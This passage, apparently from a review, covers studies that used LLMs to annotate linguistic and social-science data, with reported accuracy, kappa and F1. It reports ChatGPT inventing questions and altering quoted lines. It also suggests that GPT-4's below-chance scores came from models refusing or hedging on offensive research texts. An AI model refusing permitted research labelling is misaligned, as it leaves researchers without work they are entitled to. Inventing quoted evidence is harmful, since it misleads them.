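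The prompt defined the five tags and gave ten worked examples. Yu and colleagues revised it over three rounds, each with 100 extracts. Results improved when they renamed one tag from "specification" to "reason", and when they put the examples that contained a reason at the top. They then gave the same prompt to GPT-3.5, through ChatGPT, and to GPT-4, through Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4 got every tag right in 42 of 50 extracts, and GPT-3.5 in 25. GPT-3.5 sometimes tagged the word "sorry" as the person apologising.

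GPT-4 and a human coder then coded the same 1,000 extracts in a larger test. The human coder had practised on three sets of 100 extracts and made no mistakes on the last set. GPT-4 coded 92.7% of the 1,000 extracts completely correctly, and the human coder 95.4%. The table gives F1 for each tag.

| Tag | Cases | GPT-4 | Human coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologising word | in 902 extracts | 99.95% | 99.95% |
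| Intensifier | 44 | 96.47% | 98.85% |
| Apologiser | 164 | 95.35% | 99.39% |
| Reason | 121 | 91.91% | 89.27% |
| Person apologised to | 42 | 89.74% | 93.67% |
| No apology present | 98 | 83.33% | 94.05% |

The near-perfect score in the first row was easy to reach. Every extract contained "sorry", because Yu and colleagues had searched for it, and in nine out of ten the word was an apology. A reason can take almost any form, and both coders found reasons harder to identify. GPT-4 has a small lead there because it found 108 of the 121 reasons, while the human coder found 104. Yu and colleagues attribute the human coder's mistakes to fatigue, since the job took about four hours. The difference on the person apologised to is just as small, with GPT-4 missing seven people and the human coder five.

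A strong link between a word and a tag could also cause GPT-4 to make errors. The apologiser is usually "I". In 16 cases, GPT-4 tagged "I" as the apologiser when it belonged to another remark, as in "sorry I'm not saying the same thing", a mistake the human coder never made.

The gap between GPT-4 and the human coder was widest on the 98 extracts that contained no apology. GPT-4 wrongly tagged 28 of them and the human coder 11. Twenty of GPT-4's errors were reported apologies, and Yu and colleagues suggest that their prompt hadn't made the rule about these clear enough. One of the prompt's ten worked examples also broke the rule. It tagged "oh, I'm terribly sorry" as an ordinary apology, although the speaker was describing what businesses tend to say to people, so GPT-4 may have been following that example when it made these errors.

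The comparison with the human coder is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. First, one of the researchers judged both sets of annotations after they were made, and the human coder had practised until their judgements matched that researcher's. The coder's 95.4% therefore partly measures how well they had learned one researcher's reading of the scheme. Second, GPT-4's scores varied considerably, from 98% in the last round of prompt revision to 84% on the 50 extracts and 92.7% on the 1,000. A researcher who had stopped after the last round would have overestimated its later performance.

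### Genre in English and Slovenian

Genre labels, like topic labels, apply to whole texts, but they depend on a text's purpose rather than its subject. A page about shower cabins can be an advertisement, a news story or a set of instructions, with much of the same vocabulary in each. Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could sort web pages into nine genres, including news, promotion, instruction and opinion. They listed the genres in the prompt and explained that genre depends on function, purpose and form, but they didn't define each genre or give examples.

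People also find this hard. Two annotators with a background in linguistics coded the Slovenian texts under detailed guidelines, and their alpha was 0.71 before they discussed their disagreements. They used 24 categories, which the researchers later merged into the nine, so agreement on the nine was probably somewhat higher.

The comparison model was X-GENRE, a multilingual model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 1,700 labelled texts. Its training data included Slovenian texts from the same dataset as the Slovenian test set, but nothing from the English test set. Each test set had 100 texts.

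| Accuracy | ChatGPT | X-GENRE |
|---|---|---|
| English texts, English prompt | 72% | 67% |
| Slovenian texts, English prompt | 75% | 91% |
| Slovenian texts, Slovenian prompt | 68% | 91% |

Kuzman and colleagues call the English result "astonishing" and ask whether large annotation projects have become redundant. ChatGPT's lead is within the range of chance, since ChatGPT alone was right on 18 texts and X-GENRE alone on 13. The scoring also slightly favoured ChatGPT, because when it gave two genres for a text, a match with either counted as correct. But even a tie is impressive, because ChatGPT had seen no labelled examples, while X-GENRE had needed 1,700.

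The Slovenian results support a more cautious answer. When X-GENRE was trained on texts that the same annotators had coded, it beat ChatGPT by 16 points, much as DistilBERT beat GPT-4 on exemplars in the Aarhus study.

ChatGPT did about as well on Slovenian texts as on English ones when the instructions were in English. Translating the instructions and genre names into Slovenian lowered its score by seven points, and one answer began in Slovenian and ended in English. Seven texts out of 100 is a small difference, so only a larger test could confirm that the language of the prompt matters more than the language of the text.

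### Sorting the uses of "consider"

English speakers can say they consider someone intelligent, consider someone *as* intelligent or consider someone *to be* intelligent. According to one dictionary, the version with "as" is dying out, but checking this means separating these evaluative uses from others, such as "please consider all options". One web corpus contains 18 million instances of the verb, and only 11.5% of a sample of 200 were evaluative. A simple search can't pick out the evaluative uses, because long phrases may come between the verb and the evaluation, and the most common version has no "as" or "to be" to search for.

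Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2024), in *Large corpora and large language models*, taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify sentences through a conversation. They showed it about 500 correctly labelled sentences, then had it classify another 100 in small batches and explained each mistake. Its accuracy was 67% on the first 100 unseen sentences. After more rounds of correction, it reached 93% on 102 sentences that the researchers had labelled without looking at its answers. The process took about an hour. When the researchers later gave the same conversation to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a different account in another country, it scored 92%.

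The 93% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86, which is high by any usual standard, but a linguist using Claude to collect evaluative sentences would still get many false positives. The published precision and recall imply that 39 of the 102 test sentences were evaluative and that Claude wrongly accepted 5 of the other 63. In 1,000 sentences from the web corpus, only about 115 would be evaluative. At the same error rates, Claude would find about 109 of these but also accept about 70 of the other 885, so nearly 40% of the sentences it selected would be wrong.

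A follow-up study reduced the error rate enough to solve this problem. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, October 2025) used GPT-5 to classify all 99,406 instances of the verb in a corpus of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s. GPT-5 labelled 44,527 of them as evaluative, then sorted those by whether they used "as", "to be" or neither, making 143,933 decisions in all.

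This time, instead of conversing with the model, the researchers put everything they knew into two long prompts, tested these on three samples of 100 lines each and then let the program run. The first prompt included what they call the insertion test, which counts a use as evaluative if "to be" fits after the object without changing the meaning. "I consider him my best friend" passes, because "I consider him to be my best friend" means the same thing, while "They considered the proposal" fails. The test lets a coder settle a distinction of meaning by trying a change in form, which may be partly why GPT-5 did so well.

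The researchers checked a random sample from each task, spread across decades and genres.

| Task | Lines checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 1,454 | 99.0% |
| "As", "to be" or neither | 1,428 | 99.2% |

On the first task, kappa is 0.98. If GPT-5 made errors at the same rate on the web corpus, only about 10% of the sentences it selected would be wrong. On the second task, it correctly labelled all 246 cases with "as", where the word itself identifies the construction. Nine of its 12 errors were on sentences that shouldn't have reached the second task. One of the other three was on a sentence about failings that are "no more to be considered subject to moral condemnation", where "to be" comes before the verb and is irrelevant to the choice of construction.

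GPT-5 took under 60 hours and cost about $104. The researchers estimate that a person would have needed at least 400 hours, assuming a conservative ten seconds per line. The results confirmed that "as" has declined. They also showed a change missing from the dictionary, the growth of "to be" from almost nothing to between 15% and 18% of evaluative uses in academic prose. It remains rare in fiction. Correcting every error in the checked sample would change each version's overall share by at most 0.11 percentage points.

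It is hard to say how much of the improvement on the first study came from the newer model, since the prompt and the corpus changed too. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 was substantially more accurate than both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model probably mattered. GPT-5 processed 100 lines per request, because in batches of 200 its accuracy dropped after about the first hundred.

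The evidence on human agreement is thinner. The two researchers agreed on 98% of 300 lines, but they were judging whether the extract was long enough to show the verb, its object and any evaluation. That figure doesn't measure how often two linguists would give a line the same label.

### Discourse analysis with invented evidence

Discourse analysts study how texts present people and ideas, often by reading every occurrence of a word in its context. Curry, Baker and Brookes (2024), in *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4) three analyses that they or their colleagues had already published. They kept the default settings to use it as an ordinary user would.

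ChatGPT did reasonably well on the first task, which was to group 72 typical words from online forums about diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes take less insulin to lose weight. But it grouped the words by their ordinary meanings. It put "problem" under emotions, whereas the original analysts had read the posts and found that people used the word as a euphemism for the disorder. ChatGPT had received only the list of words, so it couldn't have identified this usage.

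The second task was to read 106 lines containing the word "homosexuals" from British newspaper articles about Islam and find those that linked homosexuality with Islam. A human analyst had found eight. ChatGPT found seven, none of which were among the eight. The two still agreed on 91 of the 106 lines (86%) because both left most lines unmarked, but kappa is about −0.08. A random selection of seven lines would include none of the eight more than half the time. When Curry and colleagues asked ChatGPT to try again, it produced five lines and said that none of them was directly related to Islam. It had also changed a word in one of the lines it quoted.

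In the third task, ChatGPT had to find the questions in extracts from five economics articles and classify each by length, form and function. Curry's original analysis had found 41 direct questions and 6 indirect ones, such as a statement that the authors "ask whether" something is true. ChatGPT found 27 of the direct questions and one indirect question. It missed 14 direct questions, which is odd because Curry had found the direct questions by searching for question marks.

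ChatGPT also listed eight questions that weren't in the articles and gave one question twice. In one case it added "true?" to the end of a statement about regions with high transport costs and listed it as a question. A human coder may mislabel a sentence but is unlikely to invent one. Researchers can catch invented questions automatically by checking that every quoted passage appears in the source.

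For the 28 questions that it shared with the original analysis, ChatGPT's accuracy varied enormously:

| What ChatGPT had to classify | Correct |
|---|---|
| Form (for example, a yes-or-no question) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Length, in three bands | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Function (for example, organising the text) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

A question's form is visible in its wording, but its function depends on what the writer is trying to do at that point in the argument. With seven functions to choose from, random guessing would have got about four right. Counting words was not the easiest of the three tasks, as might be expected, because language models process text in tokens rather than words. Ordinary software counts words perfectly.

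Yu and colleagues got far better results from GPT-4 in the same year, and the difference in prompts probably explains a good part of the gap. Their prompt defined every tag, gave ten worked examples and covered one short extract at a time, because they had found that GPT-4 was less accurate when given several at once. Curry and colleagues named the seven functions without defining them, and asked for three classifications of every question in a long passage. They also compared GPT-4's output with only one person's published analysis, so nobody knows how often a second linguist would have agreed on the functions. Their results are a fair warning about casual use of a chatbot, but weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with a proper codebook.

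### Relations that no word signals

More careful prompting doesn't always help, though. In "She took the train because the road was icy", the word "because" shows how the two parts are connected. In "The road was icy. She took the train", the reader has to work out the connection. Linguists call this an implicit discourse relation and give it a label such as cause, contrast or elaboration.

Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *ChatGPT Evaluation on Sentence Level Relations* that ChatGPT could identify most discourse relations when a connecting word was present, but that implicit relations remained very difficult. In *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung and colleagues (2024) thought that a long list of abstract labels might be the obstacle, so they broke the choice into a series of smaller questions. Accuracy hardly changed and stayed well below that of classifiers trained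 on labelled examples.

Writing out the whole meaning of a sentence as a graph is even more demanding. In Abstract Meaning Representation, the graph for "The boy wants to go" has nodes for wanting, going and the boy. Two arrows lead to the boy, because he does the wanting and would also do the going, although the sentence mentions him only once. An annotator has to recover every such link and choose the right sense of each verb from a fixed dictionary.

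Ettinger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on these graphs in *"You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator"*. The models reproduced the format and often identified the main event and who took part in it. But almost none of their graphs were fully correct, even when the prompt included examples. The models made similar errors when asked about the structure in plain English.

This is a severe standard, because a single wrong arrow makes a graph incorrect. Experts don't produce identical graphs either. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the scheme, reports that four experts' graphs of news sentences matched a jointly agreed version with an average score of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. A model whose graphs contain frequent errors can still be useful to a researcher who needs only the main event of each sentence.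 The models behind these results are also several generations old, and given GPT-5's performance on "consider", the results may no longer hold.

### Conversational repair and unwritten rules

Newer results are mixed for categories that coders have to infer. Morin and Marttinen Larsson cite Ostyakova and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model matched or surpassed human annotators on speech acts, and Fuoli and colleagues (2026), who found that leading models reached a median F1 of 0.79 on finding metaphors. Models have done less well on conversational repair, which Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating shared understanding*, define as detecting and responding to problems with speaking, hearing or understanding. For example, one person signals trouble by asking "The what?" and the other repairs it by repeating the word more clearly.

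In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues report that human annotators coded conversational repair in a collection of natural conversations with what the researchers describe as considerable reliability. They then prompted language models to work through the same decisions step by step, both on this collection and on a set of Dutch conversations in which people carried out a task together. The models agreed weakly with the human annotators on both sets, particularly on recognising that someone had signalled trouble. Words help least at that step, because "What?" may mean that the listener didn't hear, didn't understand or couldn't believe what was said, and a transcript often leaves out the tone of voice that would distinguish these meanings.

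Such disagreements may be useful in themselves. In November 2026, Riccardo Fusaroli ran a two-day workshop at Aarhus University in which 17 participants from linguistics, anthropology, computer science and other fields used language models to code repair in conversations that autistic and non-autistic children had with their caregivers. In the workshop notes, *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026), the main aim is to understand repair better, and saving labour comes last.

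Fusaroli argues that a model is a good sparring partner because it applies a codebook literally. When it disagrees with the experts, they may be following a rule they never wrote down, the scheme may have a gap, or the text may be ambiguous. Suppose a codebook defines a signal of trouble as a request to repeat or explain something. A daughter says she has seen a dragon, her father asks "You saw a what?", and the model codes his question as a signal of trouble. An expert might not, because the father is playing along. In that case, the expert is using a rule about playful questions that isn't in the codebook. The researchers can add the rule, or decide that the transcript doesn't show whether the father was playing.

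A disagreement may simply be a model error that reveals nothing about the scheme. A researcher who rewrites the codebook after every mismatch could end up with rules that suit the model but no longer capture what the experts meant. Healey and colleagues point out that coding schemes necessarily give up some detail to generalise, so no amount of rewriting will cover every case.

The reported apologies in the study by Yu and colleagues fit Fusaroli's account well. The researchers had a rule that reported apologies such as "he said I'm sorry" don't count, but the prompt didn't state it and one of the examples contradicted it. The human coder had similar written instructions but also did three rounds of practice, during which they could have learned the rule. GPT-4 had only the prompt, and its 20 errors on reported apologies revealed that the rule was missing.

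## Results across many tasks, and where they fall to chance

Most of the studies so far tested only a few codes each, so they can't show how often a language model will fail on a new code. Estimating that requires testing many tasks with the same procedure. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Caleb Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran 13 models on 20 classification tasks. The best model for each task sometimes came close to human agreement and sometimes did little better than chance.

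### Twenty tasks and thirteen models

The tasks came from existing English datasets. Ten used single utterances such as tweets, six used conversations and four used longer documents. The labels included emotions, political leanings, grammatical features of Indian English and stock film characters such as the absent-minded professor. The models ranged from a small version of FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, to GPT-4.

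All the main results are zero-shot. For each task, one of the researchers wrote a prompt, usually a multiple-choice question placed after the text. For a news article, the model had to choose whether a political scientist would call it liberal, conservative or neutral. The prompts included an instruction to choose an option even when uncertain. Each test set had at most 500 texts, and most had roughly equal numbers for each label.

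Ziems and colleagues report kappa between the best model and the reference labels for 17 of the tasks. Kappa was between 0.40 and 0.65 on eight tasks, between 0.20 and 0.38 on four, and 0.15 or lower on five. The table shows four of the better results and four of the worst, with macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The trained classifier is RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned separately for each task.

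| Task | Labels | Random guessing | Best zero-shot model | Kappa of best model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a tweet | 6 | 16.7 | 70.8 | 0.65 | 71.6 |
| Misinformation, from a headline | 2 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 0.55 | 81.6 |
| Type of figurative language | 4 | 25.0 | 62.3 | 0.52 | 99.2 |
| Function of an online comment | 7 | 14.3 | 50.6 | 0.45 | 49.6 |
| Same or different word meaning | 2 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 0.14 | 62.3 |
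| Success of an argument | 2 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 0.14 | 33.3 |
| Later toxicity in a conversation | 2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 0.11 | 64.6 |
| Empathy in a reply | 3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 0.04 | 71.6 |

On misinformation, the best model agreed with fact-checks of the articles at a kappa of 0.55. The dataset's creators had reported a kappa of 0.51 between people, but that figure measures people's agreement with each other, not with the fact-checks. A headline alone may also be too little to go on. Few readers could tell from the wording that "White House Ousts Top Climate Change Official" counts as likely misinformation. A model whose training data included the fact-checks would have an advantage.

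Ziems and colleagues think that models do best when a task has an objective answer or its labels have everyday meanings, as "anger" does. They conclude that a model can serve as one of several coders on such tasks but can't replace human coders altogether.

### How to read a score near chance

With balanced labels, kappa converts easily into accuracy. The kappa of 0.04 on empathy means the best model was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The kappa of 0.14 on word meaning means about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

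Ziems and colleagues describe the four lowest scores in the table as not significantly better than guessing, which is debatable for word meaning. The best of 13 models scored 57% on 344 pairs of texts, about 2.6 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. That would be significant for a single model chosen in advance, but the best of 13 independent guessers would score at least as high about 6% of the time. Either way, a coder that gets 43% of yes-or-no questions wrong is not useful to a researcher.

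Macro-F1 can also show that a model has given every text the same label. Suppose that half of the texts are toxic and a model calls all of them toxic. Precision for "toxic" is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.667. F1 for "not toxic" is 0, and the average is 0.333. In general, with k equally common labels, a model that always gives the same one scores

macro-F1 = 2 / (k × (k + 1))

When labels are equally common, a model that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 score, out of 100, of 33.3 with two labels, 16.7 with three, 10.0 with four and 3.6 with seven. These scores recur in the results. The smallest FLAN model scored 33.3 on misinformation, and the two smallest scored 16.7 on empathy. Two versions of GPT-3 and the trained classifier scored 33.3 on whether an argument had succeeded. Each language model's score is an average over five wordings of the prompt, so these language models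 almost certainly gave every text the same label with each wording.

A model can score below this level only if it gives invalid answers or is right less often than a random guesser. If a model answers every question and is right as often as a random guesser, its score is lowest when it gives the same label every time.

### GPT-4's scores below guessing

GPT-4 fell below that level on five tasks. On three tasks with two labels each, it scored 21.2 for word meaning, 26.9 for misinformation and 28.6 for whether an argument had succeeded. It scored 6.4 on empathy, which had three labels, and 3.7 on types of hate speech, which had six.

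Ziems and colleagues don't explain these scores, but a lack of knowledge probably isn't the cause. If all of GPT-4's answers on word meaning had been valid, a score of 21.2 would mean that it got at least 68% of the pairs wrong. Reversing its answers would then have made at least 68% of them right, and would probably have beaten the trained classifier. One pair in this task contrasts "impostor syndrome" with an "impostor friend" whom the writer was running from. It is hard to see why GPT-4 would get such pairs systematically wrong.

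Refusals and badly formatted answers are a more plausible explanation, although we can't confirm this from the published scores. In early trials, the researchers saw models hedge, refuse to engage with offensive language and invent labels that weren't on the list. They adjusted the settings to favour valid answers and scored the output by simple text matching, so an answer in any other form would probably have counted as wrong. Mixing up the answer options could have the same effect.

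This weakens two conclusions drawn by Ziems and colleagues: that GPT-4 offers little benefit over GPT-3.5, and that open models such as FLAN are the ones to recommend for most classification. GPT-4 had the highest score on nine of the 20 tasks, including stance, humour and the political leaning of articles. Its average would probably have been much higher without the five scores that seem to come from output failures.

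### Forecasts that look like coding tasks

Two of the five tasks with poor agreement required information that the text might not contain. In the toxicity task, the model received the first two messages of a conversation between Wikipedia editors and had to predict whether anyone would later become abusive. In the persuasion task, it received an online debate and had to determine whether the original poster had announced a change of mind. Both tasks involve forecasting what people will do, so a coder could not find the answer in any codebook, and an expert might also do badly.

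The trained classifiers support this reading. Even after learning from labelled conversations, the classifier reached only 64.6 on toxicity, and on persuasion it gave every debate the same label. Training can also fail for technical reasons, so the persuasion result doesn't prove that the debates contained no clues. A related task, deciding from an editor's comments whether they were a Wikipedia administrator, had a kappa of 0.26, but the comments may not reveal the editor's status.

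On empathy, by contrast, the trained classifier scored 71.6 and the best zero-shot model 35.9, so the text did contain information that could predict the labels. Clinical psychologists had rated how far a reply on a mental health forum explored the other person's situation. Specific questions counted as strong exploration, general questions as weak, and a reply with neither as none. One person wrote of feeling too hurt to do anything all day, and another answered, "I wish I even had the will to play games." The correct label is "none" because the reply contains no question, though many people would find it sympathetic. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning of empathy would often choose the wrong label on this task.

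The fifth poor result was on the grammar of Indian English, where a coder had to recognise, for example, that "Two years I stayed alone" leaves out a preposition. The best model's kappa was only 0.15, but its macro-F1 of 32.9 was well above the 3.3 for guessing among 23 labels and the 3.0 for the trained classifier.

### Labels that models fall back on

Ziems and colleagues also read samples of the texts the models had mislabelled. In the hate-speech task, the models had to choose among six categories, including threats, irony, stereotypes and "white grievance", the idea that white people are the victims. GPT-3.5 often defaulted to "stereotype", which accounted for 64% of its errors in the sample.

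The definition required a stereotype to link a group with particular characteristics. The models seemed to apply the label to almost any text that named a group, and 86% of the false "stereotype" labels were on texts containing an identity term. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because hate speech usually names its target and many correctly labelled texts must also have contained an identity term. The models also missed obvious signs of other categories, such as violent words in threats.

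GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern on politeness. It correctly labelled 76% of neutral requests and 67% of polite ones, but only 9% of impolite ones. A researcher who used these labels to compare two online communities would miss most of the impolite requests in both.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset. The researchers examined 50 tweets on which every model had disagreed with the reference label for emotion, and judged at least 18 of those labels wrong. The labels had come from an automatic shortcut instead of careful human coding. Agreement on emotion was already the highest in the study, and might have been higher with better reference labels.

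### Examples helped some models and broke others

Ziems and colleagues gave the six FLAN models three or five correct examples per prompt, which might help a model that misunderstands a label. The results were erratic. On word meaning, the largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 41.6 with no examples, 62.5 with three and 34.6 with five. On misinformation, its scores were 77.4, 53.7 and 76.4.

The oddest result came from labelling the function of online comments, such as asking a question or agreeing. The four largest FLAN models scored between 34 and 51 with no examples, but all scored exactly 3.6 with three examples, which is the score for giving every comment the same one of the seven labels. With five examples they recovered almost completely. Something about the three-example prompt probably pushed them all towards one answer, since four models are unlikely to have lost and regained the same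 ability.

Some of the gains are just as misleading. When judging whether an argument had succeeded, the three smallest models scored about 10 without examples and about 55 with three examples. A model that guessed but gave valid answers would score far higher than 10, so the examples probably corrected the form of the answers, which brought the scores close to chance.

### A test for guessing that needs no human labels

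Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, proposed a simple test for whether a model is guessing, which researchers can run before paying people to code anything. They reasoned that a model forced to apply a yes-or-no code it doesn't understand will say yes about half the time. The researcher runs the model on a sample and uses a binomial test to check whether the share of yes answers differs from 50%. With 100 texts, anything from 40 to 60 yes answers is compatible with guessing at the usual 5% level. When there are several categories, a chi-squared test checks whether the model used them all about equally often.

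One study used GPT-3.5 to code 100 of Donald Trump's tweets with 13 codes from an earlier study. One of the researchers also coded the tweets by hand, giving a human comparison for each code. The last two columns show agreement with the original coding, measured by Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic.

| Code | GPT-3.5 said yes | p-value | AC1, second human coder | AC1, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
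| Uses a hashtag | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Uses the @ sign | 51% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Has words in capitals | 48% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Refers to an individual | 57% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Criticises a person or idea | 30% | < 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mentions a party or ideology | 23% | < 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Refers to other countries | 15% | < 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Refers to immigration | 8% | < 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
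| Insults the news media | 6% | < 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Uses the "Make America Great Again" slogan | 6% | < 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Refers to the police | 4% | < 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Refers to Trump's family | 3% | < 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Refers to marginalised groups | 2% | < 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The test identified the four codes with the lowest agreement between GPT-3.5 and the original coders. Three of them concern the form of the tweet, which ordinary software can check perfectly. When Chew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its reasons, it cited the hashtag "#Lowest" in a tweet that had only the word "Lowest". It also found no capitalised words in a tweet that included "I LOVE YOU ALL".

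Only the hashtag result looks much like guessing. An AC1 of 0.58 for the @ sign means GPT-3.5 agreed with the original coders on nearly four tweets in five, whereas random guessing would have matched them on half. It agreed on about three in four for references to individuals, and at least some of its errors there came from applying the code too broadly. For example, it counted a tweet about the Democratic Party on the grounds that a party is "a group of individuals".

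The test also wrongly flagged two codes in another dataset, 100 reports on water quality in Ukraine. GPT-3.5's answers for "environmental problems" and "pollution" were split almost evenly, so both codes failed the test. Chew and colleagues read the model's reasons and found them largely valid. About half of the reports apparently did discuss these problems. The researchers warn that the test will flag any code that applies to about half of the texts, whether or not the model is guessing.

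A more serious weakness is that a model can pass this test without applying the code at all. Language models tend to favour certain labels, as the calibration step for GPT-3 showed, and the models that failed in Ziems and colleagues' results often gave every text the same label. A model that answers no to all 100 texts is as far from an even split as possible, so it passes easily.

The code for marginalised groups may be a case of this. GPT-3.5 applied it to only two tweets, and its AC1 of 0.94 looks excellent. But if GPT-3.5 coded all 100 tweets, that figure corresponds to six disagreements. Either the original coders marked four tweets and GPT-3.5 marked none of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about −0.03, or they marked six and it marked one of them, which gives about 0.23.

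Chew and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be very low for a rare code even when there are few disagreements. But AC1 can be very high even when a model has missed nearly every text that has the code. If a person marks 10 of 100 texts and a model marks none, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.89. For rare codes, researchers should report how many of the positive cases the model found.

On the remaining datasets, GPT-3.5 passed the test. It agreed with the original coding more closely than the second human coder did on BBC news topics (0.85 against 0.76), but slightly less closely on 28 categories of climate change denial (0.59 against 0.65). Chew and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 can often match human coders, and recommend reading the reasons it gives as well as running the test. These reasons sometimes revealed human mistakes, such as when a coder overlooked Melania Trump when coding references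 to the family.

### Tasks whose answers the model had probably not seen

When a test uses a public dataset, the model's training data may include the test texts along with their labels, and the model could then repeat an answer without applying any rule. Researchers call this contamination. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inflated their scores, and they couldn't check because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Contamination can't explain the poor results, since training on the answers should only raise scores.

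*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) reduced this risk by using data that authors had kept in password-protected archives or supplied on request. Pangakis and Wolken took 11 datasets from recent articles in leading journals and turned the coding into 27 yes-or-no tasks. They gave GPT-4 the original coders' instructions where available, and otherwise a description from the article. They improved each prompt using 250 texts, then tested it on 1,000 others.

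| Across the 27 tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

These F1 scores are for the "yes" label only, so they aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. The typical code applied to about a quarter of the texts. Tossing a coin for such a code would give an F1 of about 0.33, and always answering "yes" would give about 0.39, so the median of 0.71 is far above chance.

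On nine of the 27 tasks, however, precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that GPT-4 either missed more than half of the true cases or produced more false positives than true positives. Even the lowest precision in the table could be better than chance, because if a code applies to 1% of texts, a random selection has a precision of 0.01. But a researcher who counted GPT-4's yes answers on such a task could overestimate how common the code was by a factor of ten or more.

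A good result on one code did not reliably predict a good result on another. In one dataset of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one code and 0.26 for another. GPT-4 tended to do well on tasks that resembled summarising, and badly when it had to distinguish national, racial and religious identities or infer the context of a conversation. Pangakis and Wolken are cautious about this pattern, which is reasonable given that they tested only 27 tasks.

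GPT-4's most common error was applying a label where it didn't belong. Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. Pangakis and Wolken suggest using GPT-4 as a first filter, with people checking everything it marks. These checks would remove the false positives but not recover the cases GPT-4 missed, so the method suits only tasks where recall is high.

On the weak tasks, revising the prompts brought small gains, mostly in precision, and changing the temperature made no clear difference. Repeating each request at least five times was more useful. About 85% of the labels were the same in every run, and these were considerably more accurate than the rest, so a researcher with limited time could check the labels that varied first.

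GPT-4 did better than BERT on 18 of the 27 tasks when BERT was trained on 250 human-coded texts per task, but BERT did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had 1,000 coded texts for training. *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels*, a similar study of 14 tasks from protected archives, trained BERT on 1,000 labels from GPT-4 instead. Median F1 was almost as high as with human labels (0.59 against 0.62), but precision fell from 0.71 to 0.50. GPT-4's own precision was 0.51, so BERT seems to have learned to apply labels too often, as GPT-4 did.

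Pangakis and Wolken suspect that GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies because it hadn't been trained on their data. That is plausible, but their tasks may instead have been harder, and they had no matching set of public tasks to compare with. Password protection probably kept the labels, which matter most here, out of GPT-4's training data, though the model could have been trained on the same political speeches from other sources.

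### Newer models on German news

Puschmann and Meyer used newer models and German news texts with labels that had never been public. They tested the models on three tasks. The easiest was to decide whether a text was political. The next was to decide whether an article was about a particular issue, such as inflation or the war in Ukraine. The hardest was to judge whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral towards a climate policy or protest movement.

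| Kappa with the human labels | Political or not | Issue | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Small model trained on human labels | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Small model without such training | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

All three large models scored well above chance. On the two easier tasks, the small trained model matched or slightly beat them at much lower cost. The large models were clearly better on stance, but the whole dataset contained only 264 paragraphs, so the trained model had very little to learn from there.

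The results on political content are less impressive than they look, because Puschmann and Meyer tested the models only on the 944 texts, out of 1,000, on which all five human coders had agreed. Even on these, GPT-4o got 11% wrong and Claude 13%. Most of their errors were non-political texts that they called political, much like GPT-4's false positives in Pangakis and Wolken's study. On issues, by contrast, GPT-4o was almost always right when it said that an article was about an issue, but it missed 16% of the relevant articles.

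On stance, the large models' kappas were about as high as the human coders' agreement with each other (alpha between 0.54 and 0.62). But Puschmann and Meyer scored the models against the majority vote of five people, which is easier to match than a single coder because a majority is steadier than any one of its members. A fair test would have scored a sixth person against the same majority.

### OpenAI's own evaluation

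By far the largest evaluation is *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which compares GPT with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and finds it "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". The paper accompanies GABRIEL, a free program OpenAI released in February 2026 that sends a researcher's texts to the company's GPT models and returns scores or labels in a spreadsheet. The evaluation comes from people with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI charges for the use of the models, Asirvatham works there, and Mokski did while working on the paper. The company's announcement, *Scaling social science research*, calls GPT "highly accurate" at this kind of labelling.

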